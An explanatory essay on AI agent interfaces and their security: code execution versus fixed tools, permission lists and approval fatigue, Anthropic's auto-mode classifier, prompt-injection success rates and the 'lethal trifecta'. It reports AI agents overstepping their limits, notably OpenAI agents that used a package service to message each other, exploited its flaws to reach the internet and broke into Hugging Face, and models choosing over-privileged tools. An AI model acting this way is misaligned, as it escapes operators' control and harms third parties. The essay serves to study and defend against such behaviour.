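| Task | Agent | Change in cost | p-value for cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0 points |
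| Computation | Codex CLI | −6.7% | 0.25 | +2.5 points |
| Changing software | Claude Code | +14.4% | 0.12 | −1.7 points |
| Changing software | Codex CLI | −19.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | +0.3 points |

Only two of the cost differences are statistically significant, and in both, agents with the code-only set spent less. The differences in pass rate are all below three percentage points, and none is significant.

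Claude Code normally edits a file with one call to an editing tool. With only the code tool, it had to write a Python script for every edit, and it wrote about 40% more tokens on the software tasks. Much of the extra cost came from long attempts that failed. On the 49 software tasks that it usually solved with all three tool sets, the code-only set cost 4.1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

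Codex CLI saved money on the same tasks because it combined several operations in one script. It called the model about 18 times per task with either set, but its tool calls fell from 22.9 with the full set to 17.1 with the code-only set. Its scripts also limited how much text they returned. The longest 1% of results reached about 40,000 characters with the full set and about 17,000 with the code-only set.

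Removing tools doesn't save money by itself. On the software tasks, Codex CLI cost 4.8% more with only bash than with the full set of tools.

The study has important limits. Codex CLI has no setting that turns off its editing tool, so the researchers told the model not to use it. By their count, the model followed the instruction more than 99% of the time, though that count would miss edits made in other ways. They wrote the computation tasks themselves, and both companies have since released newer models. They also tested only tools an agent uses on its own computer, whereas Anthropic and Cloudflare were mostly concerned with outside services such as Drive and Salesforce.

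The study's main limitation for understanding restricted interfaces is that every agent could run code. The results show that once an agent has a shell, the choice of other tools mostly affects cost, but they don't show what an agent loses without a shell. A coding agent that could only read and edit files couldn't run tests on its changes and would probably solve fewer problems.

Agents seem to have moved to writing code for reasons of both capability and cost, at different stages. Coding agents needed to run code to do their work well. Once they could, cost became the main reason to drop the specialised tools. Office agents can often complete a task with either fixed tools or code, as with the transcript, so cost is their main reason to write code until a document or list becomes too large for the model to read.

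Savings of 20% or 25% are useful to a company that runs agents all day, but a bank might reasonably give them up for an interface it could check. None of the three sets in the study would have provided such an interface.

### Code Mode

Cloudflare's Code Mode widens what an agent can express while strictly limiting what it can affect. It uses the descriptions of the agent's MCP tools to generate functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. The model is shown these functions but has only one tool, which runs a TypeScript program. The program can contain any loops, conditions and data structures.

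The program runs in an isolate, a small, separate JavaScript environment. According to Varda and Pai, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create a new one for every program and throw it away afterwards. Commands that normally open an internet connection produce an error. The program can reach the outside world only through objects that Cloudflare calls bindings, each of which represents one of the agent's MCP servers.

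When a program calls a function on one of these objects, the request goes to a supervising program outside the isolate. The supervisor adds the password or access key and forwards the request to the right server. The model's program never has the key, so it can't reveal it. More commonly, a program gets general network access and a key for each service, and a filter tries to block everything else. Varda and Pai argue that such filters are hard to get right because it is often unclear which traffic a service needs. With bindings, the program can use only the functions the object has.

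Wikipedia made a similar choice when it adopted Lua. The bindings are an allowlist of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. As with Lampson's remedies, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the supervisor from enforcing limits, because the supervisor receives every request as it happens and can refuse it.

Code Mode gives an agent less authority than a program with a network connection and keys, but about the same authority as ordinary tool calls, which provide neither. Compared with tool calls, it adds expressive power, which lets the agent use its authority much faster. A model that deletes records one call at a time might notice after the third that something is wrong, but a loop could delete thousands before the model reads any result, unless the supervisor limits how many requests it accepts.

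The tools that the developer connects can also weaken the isolation. The example in Varda and Pai's article includes a function that fetches the contents of any web address. A program with that function can't open a connection itself, but it can use the function to make the supervisor open one, and the web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. If the agent also has a tool for reading private documents, the program can leak them this way. As in Lampson's scheme, somebody has to decide what to trust, and here the developer decides for each tool.

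OpenAI's July feature also runs each program in a fresh, isolated environment. A shell in a hosted workspace is harder to limit as precisely, because its commands can use any files, programs and connections in the workspace. Both designs are called "code execution", even though they can differ greatly in authority.

### Commercial pressure

People argued about whether companies would keep AI systems narrow long before these products appeared. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate the best action and show it to a person, who would decide whether to take it. He called this "tool AI", as opposed to "agent AI", which carries out the action itself.

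Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement won't last, first for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, if a person takes up a fraction h of a process's total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. If people account for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed, while a competitor who removes the people can exceed that limit. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, they use Google Maps because they want to reach a destination.

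The second part is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which programs to use should learn and reason better than one that can't. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions.

The evidence from agent interfaces supports the economic part of Gwern's argument, with one difference. When companies replaced tool calls with scripts, the slow and expensive step they removed was usually the model's own reading and writing, not a person's decision. Amdahl's law applies to that step too, and the companies gave the reasons Gwern's argument predicts. Human approval of an agent's actions is another slow step, and companies have been reducing it as well.

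The evidence for the second part is weaker. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain in success from the code-only set, although all their agents already had a lot of freedom. In Goyal's test, an agent with a full bash shell did much worse than one limited to SQL. This doesn't contradict the trivial proof, because the bash agent had no database and so couldn't do everything the SQL agent could. An agent with both was at least as accurate as either, consistent with the proof, but it used twice as many tokens as the SQL agent. The proof doesn't account for the token cost of having more options, which might lead a customer who cares about price to prefer the narrower agent.

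In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people want AI systems to provide services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. A summary on the forum LessWrong describes such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In his view, developers could combine many of these services to do anything a single general, self-improving agent could do. Each part would be easier to test, and independent systems could check one another's work. Drexler therefore finds the practical incentives for building the general agent "surprisingly weak".

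He accepts that competition will push people to hand over some decisions, because in missile defence or financial trading a system that waits for a person may lose. He thinks leaders will still control strategy, since speed matters less there and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

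Drexler's main claim concerns self-improving agents with open-ended goals, and the tests of agent interfaces don't refute it. An agent given an hour to fix one bug fits the definition of a service, even if it has a shell. Choosing which tool to call next is also tactical in his sense, so he would expect people to delegate it to the agent.

He was less accurate about how developers would build these services. He expected them to assemble specialised parts, partly because systems that focused on their tasks would be more efficient. SQL's low cost in Goyal's test fits that expectation. But Vercel had built d0 from 18 specialised tools and found it cheaper and easier to give a general model a shell. Companies now use the same general models, often with the same kind of shell, to fix software, summarise sales calls and answer questions about data.

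As a result, we can no longer infer much about what a service can do from its task. Vercel's d0 can't change the company's data because its connection is read-only, and Code Mode's programs can't open a network connection because Cloudflare removed the commands for it. Limits on the task, budget or running time would not have guaranteed either restriction.

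## How permission lists and approval prompts loosen

An AI agent with a shell can express any program, so what it can do depends largely on the rules for which actions it may take without asking. Those rules are also a restricted interface. People run into the limits and ask for exceptions, and the rules can come to allow more, as configuration files did.

### Rules, prompts and saved answers

According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in Claude Code can allow an action, ask the user about it, or deny it. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and follows the first match. If a company denies every command that starts with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, an engineer can't make an exception by allowing one harmless `aws` command. Claude Code enforces the rules, rather than the model, so instructions to the model can't change them.

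When a command needs approval, Claude Code shows it to the user, who can refuse it, approve it once, or approve it and choose "don't ask again". The last choice saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same project. If the agent joined several commands together, that one choice can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

Allow rules accumulate because users notice only the missing ones. When a rule is missing, the user is interrupted and can add it with a click. Nobody has a reason to look for unnecessary rules, because they cause no interruption. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allowlists partly because users soon complain when one blocks something legitimate. With approval prompts, users can resolve the complaint themselves by immediately adding to the list.

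Users can also broaden a single rule with a `*`, which stands for any text. If the rules can't express a condition, users can supply a hook, a program that inspects each action before it runs.

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval at a different point. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works in a sandbox where it can read files and, in one setting, change those in its workspace. It asks only when it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow.

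### Why a list of shell commands is hard to keep narrow

A permitted command can often do more than its name suggests. The shell is a full programming language, so an agent can combine commands, store text and use it later. Many ordinary commands can also start other programs. This is the main purpose of build tools and package managers, and some file-search utilities can do it too.

A permission rule can easily compare a command's text, but by Rice's theorem no checker can always correctly predict what a command will do. Anthropic's engineers have therefore added many special cases. Claude Code splits joined commands and checks each part. Like the Linux verifier, it doesn't let through what it can't analyse, and it asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Anthropic still calls patterns that limit a command's arguments "fragile",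 and warns that a rule against a command covers the way Claude usually writes it and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

The broadest common rules are for interpreters. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows any program to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If all three figures are shares of the same users, about 1.5% had written only narrower rules.

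Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also reports in *Agent Sandboxing* that even seemingly harmless allowlist entries gave its agent more permissions than desired. Its engineers chose to build a sandbox, where commands run automatically without network access, rather than a much more detailed allowlist.

Companies and researchers have also published advisories about gaps in these lists. Docker, whose software isolates programs in containers, describes a flaw in Cursor that Pillar Security disclosed in January 2026. The flaw meant that Cursor's automatic mode could take a dangerous action without prompting the user, even when the user had set an allowlist.

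### How closely people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approve roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 prompts if those 97 concerned harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything.

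In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

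The decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer on a real project would.

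People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for problems.

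This is plausible, but an interruption helps only if somebody notices the problem before it causes damage. Anthropic acknowledges that noticing gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips approval prompts.

### Automatic approval

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as an alternative both to the existing default, which required the user to approve every file change and shell command, and to skipping the checks entirely. Since 14 August, new sessions on several Anthropic plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another default.

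Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts actions. The system allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because people can review them in the project's version history. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and can block the next one. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls, so persuasive arguments and planted instructions can't reach it that way.

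Auto mode also sets aside allow rules that effectively let an agent run any program, such as a rule allowing every Python command. It is therefore stricter than the previous mode for the many users who have such a rule. Anthropic concedes that its list of these rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

The classifier first runs a quick check, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. It then checks the blocked actions more carefully, which reduces that to 0.4%. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

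When dangerous actions are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would block about four harmless actions per 1,000 and catch the dangerous one 83% of the time, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do its job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

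In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

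Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The effect of automatic review is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

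That reviewer answers Codex's requests to leave its sandbox in place of a person. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of the company's own use in March 2026. Of all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% went ahead. The two figures imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. As with human reviewers, a high approval rate doesn't show how good the decisions were.

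### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

An approval system responds to what an agent tries to do, and agents often try to use more authority than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured this with 544 simulated tasks, such as enrolling a student in a course. For each task, the agent could use any of six tools. Three had limited permissions, and three did the job by broader means, such as an administrator's command that bypasses the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that each tool could complete the task on its own.

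Each narrow tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it, and worked if the agent tried again. The broad tools always worked. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all three narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models tested made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 3% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors strongly affected these choices. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool in 53 tasks but started with one in only five. In 35 of the 53, it had already tried two different narrow tools.

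This definition is strict. An employee who got connection errors from two tools might reasonably turn to an administrator's tool that they were allowed to use. But reasonable steps like this can loosen a permission list. If an agent asks for a broad tool because of a temporary network fault, and the user chooses "don't ask again", the agent keeps that permission after the fault has passed.

General safety training didn't reliably help. One method reduced a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry them before using broader ones helped, but the effect weakened after tools failed.

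Training aimed at this problem worked better. Yang, Bu and colleagues showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. This lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% and hardly changed its scores on general tests. The training tasks followed the same design as the test, including the initial errors, so the improvement might be smaller on tasks designed differently.

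### Hiding tools from the model

An operator can also keep an agent from using broad tools. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a program that sits between agents and their MCP tools and shows each agent only the tools for its role. The program checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, in case that tool wasn't on the agent's list.

To compare this with instructions, Uppala wrote 200 requests designed to get agents to use tools outside their roles. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Each model had to choose a tool from a list of between 71 and 182, unless the program had filtered the list. The table gives the share of requests for which each model chose a forbidden tool.

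| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Models given no guidance weren't told which tools were off limits, so their figures don't measure disobedience, although the paper's abstract presents them that way. The allowlist figures do measure it, because the prompt named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't use a tool that the program neither shows it nor runs for it.

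Because the models had to choose a tool, the test probably overstates how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would break the rules in practice. In a separate test, Uppala let models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the prompt to restrict it, Haiku made no tool call 99% of the time. All three models were small, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but removing a tool works whether or not the model follows them. It also saves the tokens that the list would take up in the prompt, which Uppala estimates at about 25,000 per request for 500 tools.

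Removing tools is less useful if the agent can do the same work with those that remain. Anthropic warns, for instance, that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent still has a shell.

Removing tools also does not limit what passes through the permitted ones. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied agents that handle trade documents containing confidential fields. In 219 adversarial trials, agents leaked data 56 times when only a prompt restricted them and 54 times when software filtered their list of tools. Preventing such leaks requires rules about the contents of each call, which some developers write in formal policy languages. In another experiment in the paper, such a rule kept named fields from the model in all 105 cases but failed to protect confidential values outside those fields in all seven cases tested.

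### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

If constant prompts teach people to approve without reading, removing most of them could make an agent safer, as long as something else limits the damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives approval fatigue as a reason for adding a sandbox to Claude Code. Inside it, the agent can run commands and change files in its workspace without asking, but it needs permission to contact a new site. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. NVIDIA also advises requiring manual approval for network connections, and says that short, enforced lists of permitted destinations reduce approval fatigue.

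Sandboxing loosens the rules for individual commands while tightening the boundary around all of them, which is probably an improvement overall. An 84% cut reduces 50 prompts to eight. If a user behaved like the paid testers, the share of dangerous commands they caught might rise from about 5% to 17%, which is still poor. The greater benefit is that the sandbox blocks connections to unapproved sites even if nobody is paying attention.

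The case for removing prompts without adding a boundary is much weaker. Automatic review caught far more than the testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. The users who rejected 39% of Claude's plans may also be more useful reviewing a whole plan than judging one command at a time.

A sandbox has its own permission list, which can loosen in the same way. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. When a user adds a site to get a task done, they also permit everything else the agent can do through that site. For example, a site needed for downloading files may also accept uploads. Anthropic therefore suggests treating a list of permitted sites as a "capability grant".

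Companies can at least control who loosens the rules. Administrators can disable the mode that skips Claude Code's prompts, using settings that employees can't override. This gives the permission list an owner who can refuse requests, as the maintainers of seccomp and Cedar have done. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that deny rules still apply where that mode is available.

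## What agents can do with more reach than intended

An interface can give an agent more reach than its designer intended even if every permission rule works as written. Tools that are harmless on their own can do damage when used in sequence. An agent can use its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. A service the agent may use for one purpose can also carry information through its side effects.

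### Tools in combination

In 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of three abilities: reading private data, reading text from untrusted sources, and sending messages to the outside world. An agent with all three can read an instruction planted by an attacker, look up the private data it specifies, and send that data to the attacker. An agent with only one of these abilities can't leak the data this way, because it lacks either access to the data or a way to send it out.

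Someone who approves tools one by one can easily miss this, because no single tool's description shows the danger. The number of tools is also a poor guide. An email assistant has the whole trifecta with only two tools, one for reading messages and one for sending them, because a mailbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers.

The number of things an agent can do also grows much faster than its list of tools. An agent with 10 tools can make 100 ordered pairs of calls and 1,000 ordered triples, counting those that repeat a tool. In general, n tools allow n^k sequences of k calls. Adding an eleventh tool creates 21 more pairs and 331 more triples. At one minute per item, a reviewer could check the 10 tools in 10 minutes and the 1,000 triples in about 17 hours, but checking the million sequences of six calls would take almost two years of nonstop work.

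Most of those sequences are harmless or pointless. Suppose three of the 10 tools read private data, two others read untrusted text, two more send messages, and the last three do none of these. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways to pick one tool of each kind. Both kinds of reading have to come before the sending, in either order, so 24 of the 1,000 triples complete the trifecta. A rule against sending anything after both kinds of reading would block all 24 without listing them, but it would also stop an email assistant from answering most of its owner's mail.

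### Acting on someone else's instructions

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that ran on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to one directory because it kept usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

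The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". It had some authority of its own and some from the customer, and it couldn't indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have helped, since the compiler needed to write only one file in the directory. But a deputy is useful because it can do things its customers can't, so some of its authority will always be open to misuse.

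Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. If a stranger emails an assistant instructions to forward the owner's contracts and the assistant complies, the mail server receives a valid request from the owner's account and has no basis for refusing it.

Hardy's compiler could have kept the file names supplied by customers separate from those its programmers had written. But an agent's model receives its owner's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and has to determine which parts to follow. Log4j had a similar problem, which its developers fixed by no longer expanding lookups in messages. An agent's developer can't simply tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, because owners often want it to follow them, such as when they ask it to work through a checklist in a shared file.

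### How often planted instructions work

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) measured how often prompt injection makes agents misuse their permissions. The researchers connected agents to ten real MCP servers with a total of 122 tools for managing resources such as cloud computers, databases, email and files. There are about 1.8 million ordered triples of these tools.

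A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones with plausible reasons. The ordinary requests used 96 different combinations of tools, so someone who approved one combination would have learned little about the next.

Each model ran 500 trials, which paired every ordinary request with five randomly chosen attacks. It ran the full set twice, once choosing each tool after seeing the last result and once following a plan it wrote at the start. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

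| Model | Choosing step by step | Following a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average is 84.80%. Planning helped three of the four models, probably because a plan gives the agent something to compare a planted request with, but planning also makes the agent less able to deal with surprises. Models more readily accepted small acts of sabotage, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, than requests that would do obvious, permanent damage, such as destroying a database. They often requested confirmation before doing the latter.

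Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they are better at following complicated instructions. Four models are too few to establish this, and DeepSeek-v3 went from the most resistant model to the least when the agents followed plans.

These rates are for models without any added defences. The 4,000 trials used only 50 different attacks, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that an attack had succeeded. The researchers also didn't vary the number of tools, so their results can't show whether having more tools makes an agent easier to misuse. Still, these models often failed to distinguish their owner's wishes from a stranger's, even with tools that could do serious harm.

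### Side effects of a permitted service

Lampson's confined program could leak data through the customer's bill, a channel that existed for another purpose. Many ordinary services can be used in a similar way. Suppose a company forbids two employees from contacting each other but lets both book meeting rooms. They can still exchange messages through the titles of their bookings. The booking system is working as intended, because it has to store titles and show them to other people.

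Any service that lets one user leave something where another can find it can serve as a message board. A service that has connections its users lack, such as internet access, can also act through those connections on behalf of anyone who can send it a request. A designer who lists only what users are supposed to do with a service will leave out both possibilities.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

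In July 2026 a package service inside OpenAI's research network had both kinds of side effect. OpenAI describes what happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The company had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

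OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access. But agents that write software often need packages, which are ready-made code that programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog package service that downloaded packages when agents requested them. According to OpenAI's technical report, this setup was more reliable and reduced agents' direct contact with outside sites. The company says its controls balanced security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

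Agents used the service to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At first, agents left each other messages using access that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. But to reach the internet from the sandboxes used for security tests, they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which is closer to a weird machine than to a permitted use. Those flaws were useful only because Artifactory had an internet connection that the sandboxes lacked.

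The conditions were unusual. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, was also involved, but it too had reduced safeguards.

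The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, and those that could reason for longer were more likely to join in. An agent that can keep trying with little effort needs only a few successes. Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

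Some of the earliest signs of the incident came from much more ordinary work, according to OpenAI's own report, which weakens the company's description of it as an "outlier scenario". In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed. A few days later, another agent that was missing a scientific data file used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it.

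In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator control of its environment and used it to change the time. Training then rewarded it for finishing the task.

People who ran into the limits of Wikipedia's templates could ask the developers for a new feature, but these agents had nobody to ask, and training sometimes rewarded them for working around their limits. When a capable agent resorts to the kind of workaround Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warned about, it can also increase its own authority.

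### What OpenAI narrowed afterwards

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it first cut off all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes. It also blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment.

In August, OpenAI described broader changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the incident, it had paused research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each kind of work whether to resume it. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them.

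Under the August plan, high-risk work could use only saved copies of internet material, but OpenAI could let other research fetch live pages, case by case. In September, an agent in a training run still got around the restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

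OpenAI went further in October, when it said frontier models would no longer be able to go online during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*) and described an "offline world" for training and testing them in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By November, frontier training was running without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

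Operators can therefore narrow an interface even when they have good reasons to keep it wide. OpenAI's agents could still write and run programs, so the change mainly reduced their authority. The new rules work like the allowlists that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. OpenAI says putting them in place brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computation it covers.

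OpenAI made these changes only after a break-in at another company and then a second escape. The changes were also easier for OpenAI than they would be for most vendors, because its own researchers bore most of the inconvenience. They apply to research, and OpenAI stresses that customers use its models in different settings. They don't show that a company would take a popular feature away from paying customers, and Microsoft's trouble with Office macros suggests that doing so is harder.

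### What tests and one incident can show about ordinary use

The incident shows that agents can turn a permitted service into a message board and a route to the internet. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. Some of OpenAI's agents found the messages and declined to join in.

The best evidence that ordinary use is safer comes from a later test in which OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents have. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. In a separate check, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. They also involved security tests, and an agent doing office work may have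 different incentives to overstep.

A 100-fold reduction can still leave many failures if people use agents widely. If 1% of runs went wrong without the safeguards and 0.01% with them, a million runs would produce 100 failures. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure for office work could be far lower.

The absence of similar reports from customers is weak evidence that nothing similar is happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Most customers probably watch their agents less closely than OpenAI does, and a small misuse that harms nobody else may never be discovered.

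The measurements of prompt injection have a different gap. They estimate how often an attack works once an agent reads it, but not how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose a company's agents read 200,000 documents a day, and one in 100,000 contains an attack. At the 84.80% success rate Zhang and colleagues measured, about 1.7 attacks would succeed every day. At the 0.09% rate Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, one would succeed about every 18 months.

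The two studies used different models, attacks and tools, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure progress, and neither rate applies to agents in general. The share of documents with attacks isn't fixed, because attackers will plant more attacks if they work and will aim them at agents with something worth stealing.

The case for taking the lethal trifecta seriously depends less on these rates, because an agent with all three abilities can leak private data if it ever obeys the wrong instruction. Its owner can identify this risk by listing the agent's abilities. The likelihood of a leak depends on the model, the attackers and the other defences.

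OpenAI's incident is harder to generalize to ordinary use because it depended on a persistent model, missing safeguards, flaws in the package service and many agents sharing what they found. These conditions will rarely coincide for a customer's agent. But missing files and broken links are common in office work, and in Yang, Bu and colleagues' simulated tasks, temporary errors were enough to make some models use broader tools than they needed. An ordinary agent is therefore much more likely to take a first small step past its intended limits than to break into another company.

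## Designs for keeping an agent's interface narrow

Several research groups have tried to build agents that stay within their limits even when someone has fooled the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the principle behind most of these designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so none of their six designs lets an agent do arbitrary tasks.

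### Fixed menus and fixed plans

The narrowest of the six designs is a fixed menu of actions. A furniture shop's chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point them to the payment settings. The model reads the customer's message and picks one of these actions. It never sees the action's result, so text hidden in an order record can't influence it. Developers do all the checking when they write the menu, and the agent can affect only what those actions touch.

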